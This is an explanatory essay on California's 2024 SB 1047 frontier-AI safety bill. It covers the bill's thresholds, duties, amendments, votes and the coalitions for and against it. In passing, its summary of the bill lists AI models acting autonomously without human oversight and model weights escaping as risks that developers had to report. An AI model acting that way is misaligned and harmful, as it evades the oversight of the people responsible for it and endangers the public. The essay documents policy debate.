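# The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 and the coalitions it revealed on AI risk

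## What the bill required and how it passed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it to address catastrophic risk, the chance that an AI model, through misuse or by acting on its own, causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it selected models by size and cost and ignored where people used them. Between February and September, AI companies, researchers, investors, unions and members of Congress took positions for or against the bill. Because they were all responding to the same bill, their statements are an unusually good record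 of who believed what about AI risk that year.

### Origins and sponsors

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AI companies also promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, notably at international summits in Britain in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024, but these commitments were voluntary.

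In September 2023, Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which announces a plan to legislate but imposes no duties. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. He drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and said one reason for California to act was that there was no federal law on AI safety.

In California, only legislators and legislative committees can introduce a bill, and the legislator who does so is its author. A sponsor is any outside organisation or private citizen that proposes a bill, often helps draft it, and campaigns for its passage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), named three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the non-profit behind the extinction statement; Economic Security California Action, a campaign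 group on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation concerned with AI.

### Which models, which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, regulated "covered models". Until 2027, the term would cover any model trained from scratch with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Developers were to estimate these costs from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

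Each test required a model to meet both an operation count and a dollar threshold, so a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $60 million would have escaped the bill, however capable the resulting model. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the operation counts every year by regulation, while the dollar thresholds stayed in the statute and rose only with inflation. In its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Legislature might have to amend the law if falling prices brought a dangerous class of model below $100 million. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computation the bill specified, so by that estimate SB 1047 covered no existing model.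 The European Union had set its comparable threshold at 10^25 operations.

A developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies of the model, copies combined with other software, and copies modified without fine-tuning, such as by giving the model access to tools. A company that fine-tuned a model past both the compute and cost thresholds became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties itself. In the final text, a copy fine-tuned with less than the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading a cheaper fine-tune was neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court might have closed this gap, since the act called for liberal construction. The original developer also still had to test for the risks of later modification.

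The bill's term for the outcomes it aimed to prevent was "critical harm", of which there were four kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or provides precise instructions for it;
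- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The covered model or its derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have violated the bill if its model repeated the contents of a public textbook.

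Earlier drafts excluded more harms, counting a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly committee rejected that wording, giving the example of a robot that went on "a stabbing spree." The law might not have covered the attack, because the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

### What a developer had to do

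Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by what the bill called advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers who break into a network and stay there. The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model and its derivatives under its own control. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded. This mattered to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Before any shutdown, the developer had to consider whether stopping the model would disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on it.

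The bill centred on the safety and security protocol, a written plan that each developer would draw up. The bill prescribed the plan's topics but left most of its substance to the developer. The plan had to describe protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, and a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications and for the possible use of the model to build another dangerous one. It also had to set out the conditions for a full shutdown, and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer would publish a redacted copy, give the Attorney General the full version on request, review the plan every year and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

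Once the model existed, the developer had a second set of duties to meet before using it. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both release and use. The prohibition would have covered internal use, such as a developer using an unreleased model to work on its own products, because the only exempt uses were training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law.

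"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. California's Civil Code already holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its summary of existing law. SB 1047 added four considerations for a court to weigh: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of other developers with similarly powerful models, and the rigour of the developer's work on risk. The comparison meant that the standard could shift with industry practice, and a company whose precautions lagged behind its rivals' would have found it harder to defend them as reasonable.

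From 1 January 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, with an assessment of the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (its numerical parameters), the critical failure of a safety control, and autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

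The bill's whistleblower provisions barred developers from preventing employees from taking evidence of a violation to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. They also protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules to cover and the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing such risks counted as employees. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained monthly updates on the investigation.

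### Enforcement, cloud operators and CalCompute

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but developers could be fined only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one it was 30 percent. For a model just above the cost floor, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages, or order the developer to stop. The bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers.

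The bill also imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to shut down the customer's training run.

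The bill's one benefit for smaller players was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford their own. SB 1047 provided only for planning the cluster. A consortium of 14 members, drawn from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and technical experts, was to design a framework and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2026. The University of California was the preferred home. Even the planning depended on the Legislature setting aside money in a later budget.

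### How the text changed

SB 1047 went through at least ten sets of amendments between March and August, and many of the disputes over it concern wording that is not in the final bill. The March version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed set no minimum training cost, and a model below 10^26 operations could still qualify if it was likely to perform as well as one above that threshold. Before training, a developer had to determine under penalty of perjury whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a "hazardous capability". A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the other duties.

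The bill still contained the determination in early June, under the name "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce called it "a perpetual catch-22" because a developer could not test a model that did not yet exist, and could not train the model until it had made the determination. The Assembly committee conceded that the timing was confusing. It responded by abolishing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks.

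In mid-August Wiener accepted a larger set of changes, partly in response to requests from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The table compares the June text, including the Assembly committee's proposed amendments, with the enrolled bill. The Legislature also amended the bill on 3 July, so some of the differences may date from then.

| Provision | June 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
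| Frontier Model Division | A new regulator under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | No Division; a nine-member Board approves the Government Operations Agency's rules |
| Perjury | Annual certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no reference to perjury |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
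| Civil penalties before harm | Available for a violation, with no stated condition of harm | Only for actual harm, theft or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost | 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |
| Uniform pricing | Public, uniform price schedules for covered models and computing clusters | No such rule |
| Outside audits | From 2028, an auditor's certificate before use or release | From 2026, an annual audit, with no certificate before release |
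| Customer identification by cluster operators | Included | Included |

The bill lost its Frontier Model Division, which was to receive companies' certifications, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General on violations. California would still have had specialist rule-makers on the Board of Frontier Models, which grew from five members to nine, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. The Government Operations Agency would have needed the board's approval for its regulations and guidance to take effect.

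Some of the state's power to act before any harm occurred also survived the amendments. Fines now required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction over any violation, such as a missing protocol. The June version was nearly the reverse. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, injunctions, shutdown orders and orders to delete a model were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while the sentence on fines included no such condition. The final bill therefore restricted fines more but, at least on paper, allowed court orders earlier.

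The change to the fine-tuning rule added a cost floor so that small companies adapting other people's models would not become regulated developers merely because computing had grown cheap. The original developer still had a harder problem, because it was responsible for modified versions until someone else's fine-tuning reached the threshold, which was nearly a third of the compute needed to make a covered model. The Assembly committee doubted that any company could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to alter a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), and compared that with the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications. The committee responded by letting the state revise the threshold from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

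The enrolled bill kept the customer identification duty in section 22604, though at least one later account mistakenly lists it among the duties that the amendments removed. The amendments did remove the pricing rule. The section numbers in the California Legislature's final text skip from 22604 to 22606, and the rule appears nowhere else in the text.

### The votes

The bill met almost no recorded opposition until the end of August. The committee and floor votes up to July come from *Votes* (2024), a record kept by the legislative tracking service LegiScan.

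| Date in 2024 | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 16 May | Senate committee vote before the floor | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1, with 7 absent |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 19 and 22 August | Amended texts | |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments | 29–9 as announced |
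| 9 September | Bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Published figures for the last two votes differ. Some accounts give the Assembly vote as 49–15, and early press reports gave 41–9. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 ayes, which supports a count of 48–16. The 41–9 figure was probably reported before all the votes were in, since a bill needs 41 ayes to pass the 80-seat Assembly and members may add their votes later the same day if the outcome doesn't change. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, while some later tallies have 30–9. A vote added after the announcement would explain the difference, and either count was well above the 21 ayes the Senate requires.

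The California Legislature listed Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors with Wiener, all of them Democrats. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) therefore labels the bill a "Partisan Bill", based on its authors' party rather than the votes. Wiener's office called the final Senate vote bipartisan. In the Assembly, at least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for the bill, as did the Democratic Speaker, Robert Rivas, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee.

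Democrats held 62 Assembly seats, and at least two of the 48 ayes came from Republicans, so at most 46 Democrats voted for the bill. At least 16 voted against it or did not vote. Because passage depends on the number of ayes, abstaining has the same effect as voting no but attracts less notice. The 48 ayes were also six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto in the Assembly. The Senate had reached its two-thirds threshold of 27 votes, but the deadline for an override passed on 30 November 2024 and the veto stood.

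## The supporters: safety researchers, then unions and actors

Researchers and campaigners who feared an AI catastrophe proposed SB 1047 and defended it through the spring and summer of 2024. Its most famous supporters, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and many film stars, joined only in September, after the Legislature had passed it. Other unions, women's groups, a parents' organisation and dozens of academics also came to support the bill. Some later supporters cared more about the power of technology companies than about catastrophe, and at least one dismissed much of the talk about dangerous AI as marketing.

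### The case from catastrophic risk

On 7 August Bengio and Hinton wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers, together with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they warned that people could misuse the next generation of models to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons. They expected the danger to grow as companies built agents, AI systems that take significant actions without human direction.

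The professors admitted that they did not know exactly what form the risks would take or when they would appear. But they thought the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, and saw a real possibility that some would emerge "within years, rather than decades". They predicted that if California rejected the bill, the mistake would become more obvious within a year, when companies released more capable models.

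Some investors had called these fears science fiction. The professors replied that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being responsible for them, and if they were real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. But someone who thought the risk negligible could oppose the bill without contradicting themselves, because even a company that never had to pay damages for a catastrophe would have to write a safety and security protocol, run the tests and hire an auditor every year. The strength of this objection depends on how much that work would cost, and the bill covered only developers who could spend more than $100 million on training a model.

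The large developers had already promised to do much of the testing. At the Seoul summit they pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether their models had crossed them and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues quoted that pledge with approval in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), which about 80 researchers signed, roughly a third of them at Berkeley. The signatories doubted that voluntary promises would hold, because developers were under immense pressure to release models quickly and a company that took precautions would fall behind competitors that did not.

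Bengio (2024) made the same point about competition in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article published in Fortune on 15 August that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He argued that turning the pledges into law would put all the companies on the same footing, as safety rules do for makers of medicines and aircraft. Wiener had another reason to distrust promises. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he told legislative hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in a year or five years, or what profit pressures they would face.

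Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made." That was about half right, since the Seoul pledge covered thresholds and testing, but SB 1047 would have added penalties, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Supporters who called the bill light were thinking of the safety work it required, much of which the companies said they were doing anyway. The legal consequences of skipping that work were new, and they were the reason for having a law. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, told The Markup that technology companies were frightened because "liability is alien to tech."

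Bengio's article has a similar tension. He praised the bill for relying on developers' own assessments of risk, and in the next paragraph wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". These are compatible only because the bill let outsiders check the assessments, through the auditor, the Attorney General's access to the full protocol, and employees who could report what they saw.

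The professors' letter called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that the bill created no licensing regime, so developers would not need a government agency's permission to train or release a model. It also did not impose strict liability, under which a developer would pay for a disaster even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. They wrote that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The bill they were describing on 7 August still contained the Frontier Model Division and the "reasonable assurance" standard, so it was stronger than the version that reached Newsom. All four also signed the academics' open letter, which calls the amended version reasonable.

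The academics made a more ambitious argument about liability in their open letter. They reasoned that if the prospect of paying damages stopped a developer from releasing a model, the developer itself must have thought the risk of catastrophe too high, so liability would never block a release that ought to go ahead. This holds only if courts make no mistakes. A developer might believe a model was safe and still hold it back for fear that a jury would judge its precautions harshly after a disaster. The academics could answer that such a case would rarely arise, since damages for a catastrophe required both a critical harm and a failure to take reasonable care.

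The academics who signed also argued against a popular alternative, regulating only the "application layer", meaning the people and companies that use a model. They agreed that users should answer for the risks they create, but asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a model to do massive damage. Rules on applications would not stop that person. The academics wanted the cost of harm to fall on whoever was best placed to prevent it, which for some attacks would be the model's developer.

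Bengio applied similar reasoning to open-weight models. He wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in every circumstance. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This broke the developer's terms of use, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

### What the three sponsors wanted

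Wiener came to the subject through people who held these views. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and belongs to the AI safety movement, quotes a New York Times report that the senator got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. Alexander does not claim to be neutral, and his history of the campaign relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, but it is informative about how the three sponsors came together.

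The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the narrowest aim, to prevent catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who directs its parent organisation, was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Critics accused him of a conflict of interest, and he gave up his shares in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. He hoped other states would copy California, as they had after Governor Pat Brown signed a law on car exhaust emissions in 1966. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" because catastrophic threats might emerge quickly. His comments appeared in the sponsors' joint release that day, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

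Encode Justice began as a group of teenagers who wanted young people to have a say in AI policy. By Alexander's account, it grew in four years to about a thousand members on every inhabited continent. It campaigns against the harms of AI generally, and its officers presented SB 1047 as a matter of fairness between generations. In the sponsors' release, Gandhi named familiar catastrophes, such as an attack on the power grid or a biological weapon. He complained that young people would inherit a world "bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way."

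Economic Security California Action was mainly concerned with the distribution of power and wealth. Alexander credits the group with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and reports that someone made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety advocates' in a single bill. In the group's statement, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024), its director, Teri Olle, regretted a lost chance to protect Californians from harm while "democratizing access to the technology", and blamed the influence of a wealthy industry. Interviewed for Lovely's *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), Olle said the bill came down to the question "Who decides?" and that the people then setting safety standards for AI could "fit in a minivan."

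Olle campaigned for the bill to the end, even though the final version provided only a plan for the public computing cluster. This suggests that she also valued the safety rules, as a way to take decisions about AI away from a small group of people.

Wiener, Olle and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, all told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of human extinction, though opponents often described SB 1047 as a law about extinction. The bill's definition of critical harm is consistent with their account, since it set the threshold well below extinction. The lower threshold also made the coalition easier to enlarge, because a union or a women's group could worry about a power cut or a biological attack without having an opinion on whether machines would outwit humanity.

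### Unions, women's groups and Hollywood

SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, publicly called for support for the bill on 10 September. The next day The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024) quoted letters to Newsom from the union, the National Organization for Women (NOW) and Fund Her. NOW is the largest feminist organisation in the United States, and Fund Her is a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California.

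ParentsTogether Action (2024), an advocacy group that claims to represent more than three million families, wrote another letter on 17 September. Two days later Nava Voices (2024), the voice actors' association, published a joint letter with a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that campaigns for AI rules based on human rights. On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians released a letter, with signatories including Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Pedro Pascal and Ava DuVernay (Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024). By the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors counted more than 180 artists among its supporters.

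| Who wrote to Newsom | Catastrophe cited | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons | Deepfake pornography of members, theft of their likenesses |
| National Organization for Women | Experts' warnings of how dangerous AI could be | Greater harm to women and other vulnerable groups; the history of social media |
| Fund Her | A race to build "independent thinking AI" | The history of social media |
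| ParentsTogether Action | "Large-scale risks to society" | The money and power of technology companies; public computing |
| Voice actors and the Center for AI and Digital Policy fellow | None | Fundamental rights, transparency, the industry's failure to regulate itself |
| Hollywood signatories | "Grave threats" that used to be science fiction | The influence of "a few Silicon Valley giants" |

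All but one of these groups gave the risk of catastrophe as a reason for their support, but the non-specialists offered no evidence of their own for it. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, relied on experts' claims, ParentsTogether Action wrote that "many experts warn" of large-scale risks, and the Hollywood signatories cited an open letter from more than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Their letters therefore show how widely the warnings had spread by September 2024, but don't independently confirm that the researchers were right.

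Corporate power was a theme in most of the letters too, but jobs were not. That is surprising for actors, who struck for 118 days in 2023, with AI use perhaps the biggest obstacle to a settlement. One explanation is that their union, SAG-AFTRA, was protecting its members' livelihoods through other bills. In the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024), its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AB 2602, which regulates digital replicas of performers, "one of our top legislative priorities". The union was tracking 18 other state and federal AI bills that year, mainly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill*, SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that did not directly concern its industry.

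The timing of the Hollywood letter also counts against reading it as purely self-interested. A week earlier, Newsom had signed the digital replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. The signatories thanked him and then asked for a law that was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." They also reminded him that they had voted for him. Among the signatories, J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and Mark Hamill had helped him fight off a recall election in 2021. A person in touch with the signatories told The Verge that some of them felt "played" and suspected that Newsom had signed the replica bills with such fanfare so that he could veto what they called the "big one".

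Individual actors had different views about AI. Joseph Gordon-Levitt had long been close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people prioritize preventing AI catastrophe. He is married to Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Jason George, who served on the union's board and its strike negotiating team, said "I'm not afraid of AI" and asked for guardrails. The comedian Adam Conover made a video supporting the bill in which he dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but he thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks.

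NOW's letter had relied on experts' warnings about the technology, but the group changed its emphasis after the veto. In *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, Nunes wrote about social media as a weapon of hate against women and minorities, and about "unregulated Big Tech" manipulating consumers. She did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or mass casualties. She had already told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account.

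The sponsors' release also lists several unions outside entertainment: the Service Employees International Union, which has nearly two million members, the United Food and Commercial Workers, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Their endorsements are evidence of the bill's political reach, but the list does not show whether a union feared biological weapons, automation or the companies themselves, so their combined membership is not a measure of how many people worried about catastrophic risk.

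### Researchers who study present harms

"AI ethics" usually refers to research on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination in hiring software, intrusive surveillance and faked images. SB 1047 offered little to people in this field. Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted it with other state measures, which dealt with the outputs of AI systems, such as misinformation, abuse and discrimination. Wiener's bill focused mainly on the development process and on disasters that had not happened yet.

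Some ethics researchers also suspected that talk of disaster was itself harmful. Shortly before Wiener introduced the bill, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, called the story of existential risk, or a threat to humanity's survival, "a play to take all the air out of the room". She thought it kept governments from doing anything meaningful about AI in the present.

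The fight over SB 1047 is a fair test of part of that theory. If the companies encouraged talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation, the tactic backfired, because it led to a bill that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed. A more modest version of Myers West's argument, that legislators have limited time and attention, doesn't depend on anyone's motives and is harder to refute. An opinion article in The Nation (2024) pointed out that Californian legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many of them aimed at other risks. It argued that rejecting SB 1047 for ignoring those risks would be like rejecting a wildfire bill because it did nothing about floods. Newsom signed laws on digital replicas and election deepfakes while SB 1047 awaited his decision, so it did not block all other AI bills. Some Hollywood signatories had the opposite concern, fearing that the smaller bills had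 become an excuse to veto the larger one.

Ethics researchers took different positions on the bill. Signatories of the academics' open letter include Hany Farid, a Berkeley expert on deepfakes; Lydia Liu of Princeton, who studies fairness in machine learning; and Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, a Stanford doctoral student who works on AI and power. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, also signed. The letter opened by acknowledging that the signatories had "differing views about the bill and the risks it would address", so Farid, Liu and Kalluri could support a legal duty of care without ranking catastrophic risk above the problems they worked on.

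Myers West did not sign, and neither did Timnit Gebru or Emily Bender, two of the best-known critics of extinction talk, although a missing signature may reflect opposition, indifference or lack of time. In July, before the August amendments, Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, objected to the way the bill was written. But he told Fortune (2024) that its aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with what he and his colleagues had argued before.

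Advocacy groups concerned with present harms were more willing to take sides than the researchers. Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the business practices of social media companies, sponsored a petition for the bill that drew more than 7,000 signatures. It called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies" (Accountable Tech, 2024). The voice actors and their co-signatory from the Center for AI and Digital Policy treated SB 1047 as a companion to AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and asked Newsom to sign both. Their support did not depend on predictions of catastrophe, because they saw each bill as a way to make companies open and accountable.

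The borrowing of arguments went both ways. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) spoke for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic and existential risks. He said the companies believed they should "be accountable to no one" and called for legislation to hold "Big Tech" to its commitments, language that could have come from Accountable Tech.

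### Ball's warning and Alexander's reply

After the veto, some of the bill's supporters wondered whether they had chosen the wrong allies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked whether people worried about existential risk should "join a popular front" for a much larger bill. That bill would combine SB 1047 with measures on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

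Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of SB 1047, thought this would be a serious mistake. In an essay that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, he warned that the safety movement could turn into "just another generic left-wing cause". He saw this starting in September, when Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA. He wrote that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some supported the bill while dismissing the possibility of catastrophe. He thought they disliked technology, especially AI, and would support anything that hurt it.

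Ball meant his warning as friendly advice. He saw most safety advocates as pro-science, optimistic about technology and sceptical of heavy state intervention, and therefore as natural long-term partners for people like himself. He granted that an alliance with unions and campaigners against misinformation might well succeed, given how the public felt about AI. Instead, he proposed breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and negotiating them one at a time, perhaps starting with audits, whistleblower protection or transparency.

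He was right about some of the actors. Conover fits his description of a supporter who dismissed the danger, and Alexander himself thought SAG-AFTRA's letter read as though the union would back almost any bill against AI. There is less evidence that the actors were hostile to technology in general. The Hollywood signatories wrote that they believed in AI's "dazzling potential" for good. They may have been being polite to a governor who was proud of California's technology industry, but the union's record also suggests a narrower concern. Most of the bills it was following dealt with particular abuses of performers' work and likenesses, and would have left the rest of the industry alone. The actors were also not simply recruits, since a person in contact with the signatories told The Verge that one of them had written the letter.

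Alexander disagreed with Ball about the alliance's drawbacks. Left-wing critics had long accused safety advocates of exaggerating AI's dangers to advertise the companies' products. Alexander had thought this a routine insult, but now wondered whether the critics had meant it, and whether this belief had been what really kept them from cooperating. He argued that the movement had shown it would oppose large companies by fighting Google, Meta and OpenAI over SB 1047, and that socialists might now accept it as an ally of convenience. He did not think this required anyone to give up their principles. He wrote that the United States had fought the Nazis alongside "unsavory socialists" and had remained capitalist and democratic.

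Alexander's evidence for a change of heart on the left is weaker than it first appears. He quotes a passage from the socialist magazine Jacobin that describes the AI debate as "capitalism versus humanity", but it comes from a January 2024 cover story, written before SB 1047 existed. Its author, Garrison Lovely, also wrote The Verge's report on the union's letter and the article in The Nation that quoted Olle, and Alexander acknowledges that Lovely is an effective altruist. Alexander also cites Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, who did write that he had changed his mind about AI. But Robinson said he changed it because he had used the tools and found them alarmingly powerful, and he didn't credit safety advocates with standing up to anyone.

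Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) offers better evidence. It called SB 1047 the most significant AI safety legislation in the country and blamed its defeat on an industry that did not want to be liable for the harm its models caused. A socialist magazine, like the unions and NOW, had sided with a bill that a business-friendly Democrat wrote with help from safety researchers. A common opponent united them with the researchers, which is roughly what Alexander meant by an alliance of convenience.

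He was also unconvinced that Ball had a better deal to offer. Wiener had already weakened the bill considerably, and in Alexander's view the large companies had ignored the concessions and kept predicting disaster. He wanted Ball to name the opponents who would have accepted a slightly weaker version. The August amendments had won over one major developer, Anthropic, which wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed. But Ball was proposing separate bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency rather than a weaker SB 1047, so a company could accept one without also accepting liability for a catastrophe.

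## The investors, founders and open-model researchers who opposed it

Ball proposed passing parts of SB 1047 one at a time, but most of the bill's opponents in Silicon Valley wanted all of it to fail. Their campaign grew in June 2024, after the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. Its leaders were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups in their first months.

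Andreessen Horowitz launched stopsb1047.com, which gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the site carried a warning that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Y Combinator organised a letter that more than 130 start-up founders signed. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) that the letter had come together in less than 48 hours and was the voice of "Little Tech".

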